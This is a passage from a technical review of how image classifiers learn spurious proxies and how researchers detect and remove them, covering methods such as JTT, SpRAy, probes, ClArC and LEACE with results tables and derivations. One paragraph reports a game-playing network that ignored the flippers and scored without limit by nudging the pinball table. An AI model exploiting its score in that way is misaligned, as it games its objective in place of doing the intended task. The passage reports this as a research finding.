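| Group DRO | Yes | 84.6% | Creager and colleagues |

The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because even the results for ordinary training differ by twelve points between them. Within each set, every method except LfF recovers most of what full group labels would give.

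Liu and colleagues also found that JTT's error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the pictures that mattered most, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. Landbirds on water were about seven times as common in the set as in the training data. Together with the group sizes, these figures imply that counterexamples made up a little under half of the error set. Nearly all the rest were waterbirds on water, where the background matches the bird. Waterbirds are only 23% of the training data, and Liu and colleagues suspect that their rarity made them hard to learn. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so part of JTT's gain seems to come from balancing the classes rather than from finding counterexamples.

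In ***Sebra***, Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) rank examples instead of dividing them into two groups. They assume that examples with more proxies are easier to learn. In their illustration, cows mostly stand on grass in daylight and camels mostly stand in deserts at night. A network first separates the animals by background. If one removes the pictures that this rule explains, the network uses the lighting, and it learns the animals themselves only after one also removes the pictures that lighting explains.

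In each pass through the data, Sebra keeps the examples whose loss is still high and gives more weight to the easier ones among them. The weight $u$ minimises $u\ell + \beta(u \ln u - u)$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\beta$ is a setting. Setting the derivative $\ell + \beta \ln u$ to zero gives $u = e^{-\ell/\beta}$, so the weight falls exponentially as the loss rises. Once the network has learned an example, Sebra removes it from training and adds it to the ranking. A final network then trains on pairs of examples chosen by rank, learning to represent an example similarly to those with fewer proxies and differently from those of the same rank. Kappiyath and colleagues report better results than earlier unsupervised methods on five benchmarks, including CelebA and ImageNet. The ranking helps when there are several proxies, since a single division of the data can correct one and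 leave another in place.

### When the assumption fails

When the correlation is complete, the training data contains none of the counterexamples these methods search for. In the two-feature model from the previous section, every training example has the same margin and therefore the same loss, so loss can't distinguish one example from another. EIIL also fails, because every picture with a given background has the same label, and no division of the pictures can make the labels for that background differ between contexts. Real pictures vary in difficulty, so some will still have a high loss, but the proxy also indicates the right answer for those pictures, even if they are repeated ten times.

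An experiment in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* supports this reasoning. It used the image dataset MPI3D, with some combinations of attribute values missing from the training data. Existing methods for unknown proxies did no better there than ordinary training. Sebra would face the same obstacle with the cows and camels if every cow stood on grass and every camel in a desert. The background would then be enough to classify every picture, leaving none from which the network could learn the animals.

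Performance also falls as counterexamples become rarer. Nam and colleagues tested LfF on a ten-digit version of coloured MNIST, using test pictures with no link between digit and colour. When 5% of the training examples were counterexamples, LfF scored 85.4% and ordinary training 77.6%. With 0.5%, LfF scored 63.4% and ordinary training 35.3%. LfF's advantage grew, but its accuracy dropped by 22 points. The newer method of Zhao and Zhang did better on a similar dataset, scoring 98.2% with 5% counterexamples and 89.0% with 0.5%. On ordinary objects with a visual corruption as the proxy, its accuracy fell from 78.1% to 55.3% with the same reduction in counterexamples. Even 0.5% of 60,000 training pictures is 300 counterexamples, so these results don't show how the methods perform without any.

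The assumption can also fail because the core feature is easier to learn than the proxy. Nam and colleagues made colour the answer and the digit the proxy. A model trained in the ordinary way then scored 99.97% on pictures with no link between the two, compared with 50.3% when the digit was the answer. With colour as the answer, losses on counterexamples and on other examples were almost indistinguishable. They call such a bias benign because there is nothing to correct.

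Applying a correction anyway, as a precaution, can turn a sound classifier into a bad one. Creager and colleagues varied the proportion of wrong labels in Coloured MNIST, which sets how well shape predicts the label. With more than 20% wrong labels, colour was the better predictor, the reference model used colour, and EIIL did at least as well as IRM. With fewer than 10%, shape was the better predictor and ordinary training worked well, but EIIL failed. The reference model had used shape, so the artificial contexts were best suited to removing shape. When they substituted a reference model that used only colour, EIIL did well at every proportion of wrong labels. The method can therefore remove a proxy if its first stage finds one, but nothing in it shows when the first stage has found the core feature instead.

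Wrong labels cause another problem, because networks tend to fit correctly labelled examples first and mislabelled ones late. Nam and colleagues compare this to the late learning of counterexamples. Mislabelled examples and counterexamples both have high losses early in training. If 0.5% of the training data are counterexamples and 2% are mislabelled, a network that relies on the proxy gets both wrong, so about four fifths of its errors are labelling mistakes, and JTT would repeat them all. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), which studies scores for choosing training examples, likewise describes high-scoring examples as often noisy or difficult.

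Wrong labels do less harm in Coloured MNIST, because they are unrelated to colour. In the table at the start of this section, colour is wrong in 15% of examples, and shape is right in three quarters of those. A method that gives those examples more weight therefore still strengthens the model's reliance on shape overall.

A weak proxy is even harder to find. Mulchandani and Kim trained a network to tell men from women using CelebA photographs in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. The data therefore contained no counterexamples to the rule that glasses mean a man. A fairly small number of men with glasses was enough to make the network misclassify many women with glasses. Yet the pictures with glasses could not be identified from their losses, even when half of the men wore them.

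Their next experiment showed which examples were responsible. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, and measured each picture's difficulty by the network's error on it early in training. They then drew a line through the centre of 100 pictures from one class. A network trained with the line on the 100 easiest pictures hardly used it, but one trained with the line on the 100 hardest relied on it heavily, presumably because the line was most useful where the object was difficult to recognise.

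Mulchandani and Kim therefore delete a small part of the training data that contains these difficult examples, then train on the rest. JTT does almost the opposite, repeating difficult examples on the assumption that their proxy is wrong. The difficult examples that data pruning removes may contain a proxy that is right, so a high loss doesn't show whether an example should be repeated or removed.

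The deletion also has to come before the final training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) continued training networks that had already learned a rare proxy, this time without the examples that contained it. After 70 more passes through the data, as many as in the original training, the networks relied on the proxy about as much as before on all three datasets. The two-feature model predicts this result for clean data.

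### Choosing settings without group labels

The Waterbirds results for LfF and JTT also depend on group labels. Neither method uses them in training, but Liu and colleagues chose each method's settings, such as the length of the first training run or the number of repetitions, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they instead chose settings by average accuracy, which needs no group labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5% for JTT and from 78.0% to 44.1% for LfF. On CelebA, it fell from 81.1% to 40.6% for JTT and from 77.2% to 24.4% for LfF.

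Both methods ended up below the 72.6% that ordinary training reached on Waterbirds, although group labels had helped to choose the settings for that figure too. A validation set with group labels also contains counterexamples and identifies them. So the results show that these methods can work without marked counterexamples in training, but not that they can work without any at all. They don't need many, since JTT kept its accuracy with a Waterbirds validation set of 119 pictures, though its accuracy fell to 76.0% with half that number.

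Average accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a method's settings because it may hardly change when they do. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) describes a method that removes connections from a trained network to reduce its use of a proxy. On CelebA, average accuracy changed little until the method had removed about 70% of the parameters. Worst-group accuracy varied much more and was best when 40% to 50% were removed, a range that average accuracy alone gave no good reason to choose.

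Later researchers have tried to do without group labels at this stage too. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* uses a network pretrained without labels to extract information about the proxy, which then guides both training and the choice of settings. In *Exploiting What Trained Models Learn for Making Them Robust to Spurious Correlations*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2025) present EVaLS, which uses the losses of an ordinary model to assemble a more balanced set of examples and retrains only the last layer on it. To choose settings, EVaLS infers artificial contexts in the validation data and selects the model with the highest accuracy in its worst context. Ghaznavi and colleagues report worst-group accuracy competitive with that of other methods.

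Zhao and Zhang first train a model on a random tenth of the data, so that it overfits to the most common pattern. They take the half of each class on which this model is most confident, which should contain few counterexamples, and train a second, more biased model on it. They use the second model's predictions as proxy labels for the whole training set, and weight the examples so that each class has the same mix of proxy labels. Their method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.6%, compared with the 91.4% they list for group DRO. They chose the final model by its accuracy on the worst class, which needs only ordinary class labels.

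This nearly closes the gap on Waterbirds, but Zhao and Zhang used true group labels on the benchmarks to show that the defaults of one tenth and one half were good choices, so the defaults rely partly on labels that a new dataset would not provide. They also warn that the method may be less effective when overfitting doesn't reveal the proxy.

The theorem applies to validation as well as training. If the contexts in a validation set come from a model's own errors, and that model relied on the core feature, the worst-context score will favour a classifier that ignores the core feature. Adding information from elsewhere avoids this. ZIN, Lin and colleagues' method, infers contexts using an additional variable, such as when or where each example was collected. In *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, Han and Zou (2024) compare the training data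 with a second dataset that has a different mix of groups, and look for a feature whose link to the label changes between them. They suggest that the second dataset could also come from resampling the training data unevenly. But a resample contains no new information, so choosing which examples to sample more often would again require an assumption about the proxy.

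## How can a proxy be detected when the model makes no visible mistakes?

Training data alone can't show which of several features is the proxy. But researchers can find out which features a particular model uses by examining how it arrives at its answers, even when every answer so far has been right. Editing inputs and comparing models that disagree on new inputs can also expose a proxy, and later sections cover both methods.

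### Which parts of the input produced the answer

Attribution methods divide a model's output among the parts of its input. For an image, the result is a heatmap, or saliency map, that marks the pixels that contributed most. One such method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the output score $f(x)$ and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron $j$ divides its share $R_j$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

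$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j, \qquad \sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

The second equation states that the scores of all the pixels $p$ add up to the output.

In the two-feature model with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, training leads to weights proportional to $(1, 2)$. With exactly those weights, the example $(1, 2)$ gets a score of $1 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$. The answer is correct, but attribution shows that the proxy contributed 4 of the 5 points and the core feature contributed 1.

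In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) applied attribution to a real case. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported classifiers that accurately detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their positive images typically came from one source and their negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources matched the label completely. DeGrave et al. recreated such a dataset with 408 positive images from publications and websites and about 112,000 negative images from a single US hospital. Their classifiers did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals.

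That loss suggested a proxy but didn't identify it. The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm, the shoulders and the left-right markers that radiographers place on images. To test the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. The researchers also made 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score more than the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's score more.

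DeGrave and colleagues also explain that a test at another hospital can't replace this kind of inspection, because a classifier could keep some of its accuracy there by using the same proxies. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex or the X-ray view could still do so at new hospitals, and differences in patient positioning appeared in both the American and the Spanish data. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from signs of the disease.

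### Sorting the heatmaps of a whole dataset

Someone has to look at the heatmaps, and a few may not be enough. In an account of the COVID-19 study by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), co-author Joseph Janizek warns that a system may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that problems only become clear over many. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, reduces the amount of looking. It has four main steps:

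1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering, which treats them as points in a network of similarities and uses the network's eigenvalues to find groups.
4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues, which indicates well-separated groups, and show those groups to a person.

SpRAy groups heatmaps instead of images, so two pictures of horses fall into different groups if the model recognised them in different ways. Lapuschkin and colleagues tried this on an older type of image classifier, using PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They found four strategies for recognising horses. One used the horse and rider, another used wooden hurdles and other riding equipment, and two used a source tag in the corner of the picture, one for upright pictures and one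 for wide ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. When the researchers pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

A neural network trained for the same task did not depend on the tag, but SpRAy found a different proxy in it. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of the others. The padding on aeroplane images was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this.

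The clusters stand out because the model processes some pictures differently from others. If every horse picture had the tag and the model used it every time, there might be only one cluster. Its heatmaps would still highlight the corner, but clustering them would show little more than looking at a few of them.

### Features inside the network

A heatmap shows which parts of an image a classifier relies on, but not which features of those parts. If a map highlights the shoulders in an X-ray, the classifier might be using their position, brightness or sharpness. Other methods therefore examine activations, the numbers that a network's inner layers compute.

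A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a named feature, such as the AP view, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the network encodes the feature but may not use it. TCAV also checks whether the network uses the feature. It finds the direction in the activations that separates examples with the feature from examples without it, then calculates whether a small move in that direction would raise the score for a class. Both methods need someone to name the feature and supply examples of it.

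A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a named feature. It is a second, smaller-scale model that learns to rebuild a layer's activations $h$ from a long list of features $s$, only a few of which should be active at once. A common version computes $s = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and rebuilds the activations as $\hat{h} = W_d s + b_d$. It trains the weights to minimise

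$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i s_i,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty on active features. An analyst can then find the features that contribute most to a class and look at the images that activate them. A linear probe is the more direct tool for a proxy that someone has already named, so the attraction of a sparse autoencoder is that it may reveal one that nobody has.

Complete correlation is a problem for both autoencoders and probes. In the two-feature model, every training example is $(a, b)$ or $(-a, -b)$. An autoencoder trained on these examples can rebuild them perfectly with one feature for each answer, and the penalty doesn't favor separating the core feature from the proxy. A probe trained to read the proxy from the same examples would learn a direction that mixes the two. Real activations vary more than this, but in general both methods need data in which the features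 occur separately, and the probe also needs labels for the proxy. These examples needn't be counterexamples, since they don't need labels for the original task.

Another approach splits the heatmap itself. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, divide a layer's activations into groups of directions, or subspaces, and give each subspace its own heatmap. If $U_k$ contains the directions of subspace $k$, the subspace contributes

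$$R_k = (U_k^\top h)^\top (U_k^\top c)$$

to the output, where $c$ describes how the output responds to each activation. The method chooses subspaces by their contribution to the prediction, so it ignores patterns that vary a lot but don't affect the answer. For a photograph of a basketball game, it split one heatmap into four, for the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. A person can then judge each separately, and Chormai and colleagues use the method to find and remove proxies.

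### Proxies that nobody suspects

In these successes, the researchers often had an idea of what to look for, or enough expertise to recognise it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also help people who don't suspect the proxy. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class as the proxy. They counted a model as dependent on the proxy if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the proxy's class when they added the proxy to images the model had assigned to other classes.

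On tagged images, heatmaps highlighted the tag, and TCAV detected it when the researchers tested for it specifically. Neither method reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

In a second experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants were told that the classifier might depend on a proxy. The table gives the median ratings.

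| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Model using a proxy, no warning | Model using a proxy, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, heatmaps and TCAV lowered the faulty model's median rating by one point, to the middle of the scale, which indicates some doubt but not rejection. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model.

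The objection is stronger when the inspected images don't contain the proxy. In the two-feature model, the input $(1, 0)$ gets a score of 1, and LRP attributes all of it to the core feature, as it would for a model that ignored the proxy. Similarly, a hospital that checks a purchased classifier on its own untagged X-rays may see nothing wrong in the heatmaps, however much the classifier depends on tags. This is less of a problem for the developers, because any proxy the model learned must appear in the training data.

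Heatmaps can also raise false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps often highlighted a tag even when the model didn't use it. A highlighted tag is therefore only a reason to test further, as DeGrave's team did by exchanging the markers.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They also criticised the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues had used alongside the user study. In their version of one score, pure-noise heatmaps got 0.996 and ideal heatmaps 0.991, so the score did not separate useful explanations from useless ones.

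Their alternative replaces the human with a classifier. For each artificial proxy, they trained 100 models that depended on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then had it judge the remaining 60 models from single explanations. On images of simple shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80% to 89% with influential training examples, compared with 50% for guessing. With heatmaps, it was also right 84% to 90% of the time on images that lacked the proxy but belonged to the class that normally had it.

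This answers part of the objection, because explanations can contain traces of a proxy that isn't in the image. But Cardozo and colleagues trained each detector on models in which they had planted the proxy it was meant to find, which isn't possible when the proxy is unknown. They present their result as a reason to develop better ways of using explanations.

The discovery of the blue padding with SpRAy is better evidence that explanations can reveal an unsuspected proxy. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test a method that compares heatmaps across a whole dataset, so their results don't contradict this finding. However, it is one success in one dataset, and we can learn little from it about how often the method misses a proxy.

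Another approach is to check the data for many possible proxies before training a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each respond to one known property of an X-ray, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detector can separate the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the others, that property could serve as a proxy. The detectors found both sharpness and contrast proxies in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method only tests for properties that have a detector.

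### Shared features behind the same prediction

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) searches for a proxy without requiring anyone to interpret a heatmap. It starts from the idea that if a model gives the same answer to examples of different classes, those examples may share a feature that the model wrongly relies on. For example, a landbird on water that the model classifies as a waterbird shares its background with real waterbirds on water.

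The method takes the activations $v$ that enter the network's last layer and projects them onto a smaller space, which the columns of a matrix $A$ define:

$$s = A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top v.$$

It adjusts $A$ so that the last layer, given only the projection $s$, reproduces the model's original predictions, both correct and incorrect. A second term in the loss keeps $s$ close to $v$. In the bird example, the background can meet these requirements but the bird's appearance can't, because it would indicate the correct label for the misclassified landbird. Zheng and colleagues then retrain the last layer so that it can no longer predict the label from $s$.

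Without group labels, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds and from 45.6% to 83.4% on CelebA. It searched for the proxy in half of the validation set, which the model had not seen in training. When Zheng and colleagues used the Waterbirds training set instead, accuracy hardly improved, because the model got most of those examples right.

ShortcutProbe relies on a model's visible mistakes, which this section assumes are missing. If the model makes no errors, ShortcutProbe instead uses the half of each class with the higher loss. This doesn't help in the two-feature model, because projecting onto the core feature and projecting onto the proxy both give the right answer for every example. The search therefore doesn't favor the proxy, and retraining against its result could even remove the core feature.

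The accuracy gains are also weak evidence that the search found the right feature. On CheXpert, another collection of chest X-rays, retraining with a random, untrained projection worked better than retraining without one, so some of the benefit must come from something other than identifying the proxy.

### Warning signs during training

A proxy might also be detectable from how a model learns. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, tested whether measurements from training can predict that a model will soon do worse off-distribution. The models learned to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in images where a coloured pixel in the corner matched the label perfectly. The off-distribution images showed the same digits without the pixel.

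At each training step, Monin recorded nine quantities, including the loss, the size of the gradient and the model's confidence. A logistic regression used summaries of the last 100 steps to predict whether a lasting gap between accuracy with and without the pixel would open within the next 200 steps. A gap counted as lasting if it exceeded five percentage points in most of the steps that followed. On new training runs of the same kind of network, 74% of the predictions were correct, compared with 50% for a predictor given only the length of training so far.

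Recent history mattered more than the current state. When the predictor used only the current values, its accuracy fell to 63%. In runs where no gap appeared, it gave false warnings in at least three quarters of the periods it checked, compared with about 3% when it used the full summaries.

The warning didn't carry over well to a different type of network, where accuracy fell to 58%. A predictor that used only measures of confidence and uncertainty did better, at 65%. The networks were small and the proxy was a single pixel, and Monin doesn't claim that the same signs will appear in larger models. The predictor also had to learn from earlier runs in which the gap was known, and measuring that gap required labelled images without the pixel. Even a correct warning wouldn't identify the proxy, though developers could use it to decide when to start looking for one.

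### Proxies inherited from models trained without labels

Many developers train a small classifier on top of a foundation model instead of training a model from scratch. The foundation model has already learned general-purpose features from a large dataset, often without labels for any particular task. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) shows that the classifier can inherit a proxy from the foundation model.

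The researchers built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a model already trained on medical images. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every image from the US hospital archive correctly, but wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the COVID-negative images from the other, more varied source. To find the cause, they used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why a model represents two images as similar. It divides the similarity score among pairs of image parts, one from each image. For pairs of COVID-19 images, much of the similarity came from text printed on both X-rays. This analysis used no diagnosis labels or records of where the images came from.

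Other foundation models had different proxies. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, represented two garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo, whereas two models trained only on pictures relied on the trucks themselves. When the researchers added a logo to every test image, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. For pictures of fish, all three models responded mostly to the people holding them and hardly to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute such preferences largely to the training methods. For instance, text and faces help to match a picture with its caption, so CLIP's training encourages it to represent them strongly whatever the later task.

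They also examined anomaly detectors, which learn what normal products look like and flag anything unusual. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection (2020)* had already found that every such model it tested relied on proxies in at least some cases. Kauffmann and colleagues traced one detector's reliance on a proxy to fine, high-frequency detail in the image background. An ordinary heatmap showed some unexplained contributions there, but their cause became clear only when the researchers analyzed the detector's output by image frequency as well as by pixel. When they switched to image-resizing software that smooths out such detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Analyzing frequencies might also help with proxies like Adebayo's blur, which have no distinct shape for a heatmap to outline, provided the analyst thinks to try it.

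### Deciding whether a feature is a proxy

All these methods produce a candidate, and some produce only a warning or a set of directions that a person still has to interpret. Even when a method shows clearly what a model uses, someone still has to decide whether the model should use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that played a pinball video game and found that it ignored the flippers and scored without limit by nudging the table so that the ball kept crossing the same switch. This is an excellent way to get a high score, but it is a proxy if the network is meant to play pinball as people do on a real table.

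Interpreting the COVID-19 heatmaps requires the same kind of judgement. DeGrave and colleagues treated the outline of the heart as suspicious because radiologists don't normally use it to look for COVID-19. In the PadChest task, where the classifier detects enlarged hearts, the same outline is the core feature. The two heatmaps could look identical, so identifying which one shows a proxy requires knowing what each classifier is for.

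## Once the proxy has been named, can it be removed without counterexamples?

A radiologist who says that the view should play no part in the diagnosis supplies the information that the PadChest images lack. In the two-feature model, knowing that $x_2$ is the proxy is enough to remove it. Setting $x_2$ to zero in every input makes the trained classifier's score a positive multiple of $x_1$, so the score has the right sign on every example, including those with the proxy reversed.

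A real network doesn't keep the view in a single labelled number, so the corrector also has to find out how the network represents it. The corrector can then edit the trained network or block the proxy during training. With a language model, the corrector can also describe the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts.

### Projecting out the proxy's direction

Suppose the presence of the proxy moves a layer's activations $h$ along a direction $v$ of length 1. The corrector can replace the part of $h$ that lies along $v$ with a fixed value, taken from a reference point $z$:

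$$h' = h - v v^\top (h - z).$$

Anders and colleagues introduced two methods of this kind in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019). Both find $v$ with a linear probe for the proxy. Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC) takes $z$ from examples without the proxy, so the later layers process every input as if the proxy were absent. The augmentative version (A-ClArC) takes $z$ from examples with the proxy, so the later layers process every input as if the proxy were present.

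Suppose a classifier is trained to tell cars from horses, and every training picture of a car has a patch. A-ClArC in effect adds the patch to the horses, and the network misclassifies them as cars. The network therefore has to be fine-tuned on the correct labels, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains. The patched horses are counterexamples, although they exist only as activations.

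P-ClArC needs no fine-tuning if the network already classifies patch-free pictures correctly, but complete correlation between patch and class does not guarantee this. Suppose every car is $(1, 3)$ and every horse is $(-1, 0)$, where the second number represents the patch. The maximum-margin classifier has the score $2x_1 + 3x_2 - 4.5$. Removing the patch from a car leaves $(1, 0)$, which scores $-2.5$, so the car is classified as a horse. Fine-tuning on the same pictures with the patch removed corrects this without counterexamples.

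Fine-tuning can also undo the correction. The *Reproducibility study* warns that the network may learn a new representation in which the proxy no longer lies along $v$. Only the layers before the projection can cause this, so freezing them should prevent it.

Finding $v$ is a harder problem, because a probe trained on data where the proxy and the core feature are completely correlated mixes the two. In the two-feature model, the probe finds the direction $(a, b)$, and projecting that out makes all the training examples identical.

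Estimating $v$ within a single class avoids this mixture, but the result may not apply to other classes. Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC without retraining on a version of Coloured MNIST, and its performance varied widely. They suggest that the directions, each estimated from one class, may have transferred poorly to the others. *Probing the Probes* (2025) adds that a probe can be highly accurate while relying on features that merely accompany the named concept, so a direction estimated for a proxy can reflect those features instead of the proxy itself.

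The cleanest data for finding $v$ are pairs that differ only in the proxy, such as the same photograph with and without a patch. These pairs need no labels for the original task. They are easy to make when the proxy is a patch, but it is harder to turn an existing PA X-ray into an AP one.

### What it means to erase a feature

Removing the direction of one probe may leave enough information for another probe to find the proxy. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues derive an edit that rules this out for linear classifiers. Let $X$ be the activations and $Z$ the feature to erase. They prove that no linear classifier can predict $Z$ better than a constant guess exactly when the average of $X$ is the same for every value of $Z$. The smallest edit that achieves this is

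$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}} W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]), \qquad W = (\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+},$$

where $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is their covariance with the feature, and $^{+}$ marks a pseudoinverse, which works like an inverse even for matrices that lack one. The formula starts by subtracting the mean. Multiplying by $W$ then rescales the activations so that they have equal variance in every direction, and $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with $Z$. Finally, $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling, and the edit subtracts the result from $x$. For a proxy with two values, this removes a single direction.

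The edit does little damage compared with older methods. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase part-of-speech information from a language model. Iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction, had removed 360 dimensions after 20 rounds without fully erasing the feature.

Belrose and colleagues also tried to stop a classifier from using gender to predict people's professions from short biographies. They measured the difference in how often the classifier correctly identified women's and men's professions.

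| Classifier | Accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After erasure | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After erasure, then refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting the classifier on the edited activations restored most of the gap, even though no linear classifier could predict gender from those activations on the data used for the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can happen because a feature that is linearly undetectable in the data as a whole can still be detectable among examples with the same answer.

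The noisy two-feature example shows how. The core feature $z_c$ is right 75% of the time and the proxy $z_p$ 85% of the time, with independent errors, so their covariance is $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$. Applying LEACE to the proxy changes $(z_c, z_p)$ into

$$(z_c - 0.35\,z_p,\; 0).$$

The first number no longer correlates with the proxy overall, but among examples with the same answer, it tends to be lower when $z_p = +1$ than when $z_p = -1$. LEACE has subtracted some of the proxy from the core feature to cancel the correlation between them, including the part that arises because both predict the answer. This can cause errors when the core feature is graded. For example, a weak but correct reading of 0.2 becomes $-0.15$ when the proxy is $+1$, which has the wrong sign.

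He and colleagues prove that no linear edit can avoid this conflict. Suppose the proxy can't be detected linearly among examples with the same answer. Those with the answer 1 then have some average activation $m_1$ whatever their proxy value, and those with the answer 0 have an average $m_0$. Write $\pi_z$ for the share of examples with proxy value $z$ whose answer is 1. The averages for the two proxy values differ by

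$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0).$$

LEACE makes this difference zero. If the proxy is associated with the answer, the first factor isn't zero, so $m_1$ must equal $m_0$, and no linear classifier can predict the answer any more.

In the extreme case, the proxy and the label are completely correlated. This is true of view and diagnosis in the PadChest training data, so making the average activations equal for both views also makes them equal for both diagnoses. LEACE would therefore remove every linear trace of the diagnosis.

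He et al. tested the conflict on chest X-rays that show a collapsed lung, which often occurs with a chest tube. They treat the tube as private information to protect, but the same mathematics applies to a proxy. After LEACE, predicting the tube from the activations worked less well than predicting it from the diagnosis alone, so a standard check would have suggested that the erasure had succeeded. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their version, TC-LEACE, removes the average differences within each diagnosis and recovers most of the diagnostic performance that LEACE loses.

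TC-LEACE is better suited to removing a proxy, because it makes a linear classifier's average score for a given diagnosis the same with and without the tube. But fitting it requires labelled examples of all four combinations of diagnosis and tube, including the two counterexample combinations that a completely correlated dataset lacks.

### Switching off the units that carry it

Another way to edit a network is to switch off individual units. This works best if each unit represents only one thing, but units often represent several. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) found some last-layer units that responded to the proxy, some that responded to the core feature, and some that responded to both. Removing the proxy completely would mean switching off the mixed units too, which would also remove part of the core feature.

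Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, try to separate the mixture first. They train a sparse autoencoder on the activations that enter the last layer and measure how strongly each of its units correlates with the proxy's presence. They zero out the 1% of units with the highest correlations, rebuild the activations from the rest, and pass them to the original last layer. No part of the network, including the last layer, needs retraining.

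One of their tests used photographs of skin tumours. Half of the benign tumours and 0.5% of the malignant ones were pictured with a coloured bandage, so networks tended to misclassify malignant tumours that had bandages. To find the units for bandages, the researchers needed only 25 benign pictures with a bandage and 25 without. The table compares this with deep feature reweighting, which refits the last layer on pictures from all four groups, here 25 from each. For Waterbirds, the 50 annotated pictures likewise came from one class of bird.

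| Images and network | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, 1% of units off (50 pictures, one class) | Worst group, reweighting (100 pictures, all groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.3% | 20.6% |
| Skin, AlexNet | 38.6% | 51.6% | 47.0% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 81.8% | 78.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 45.6% | 58.4% |

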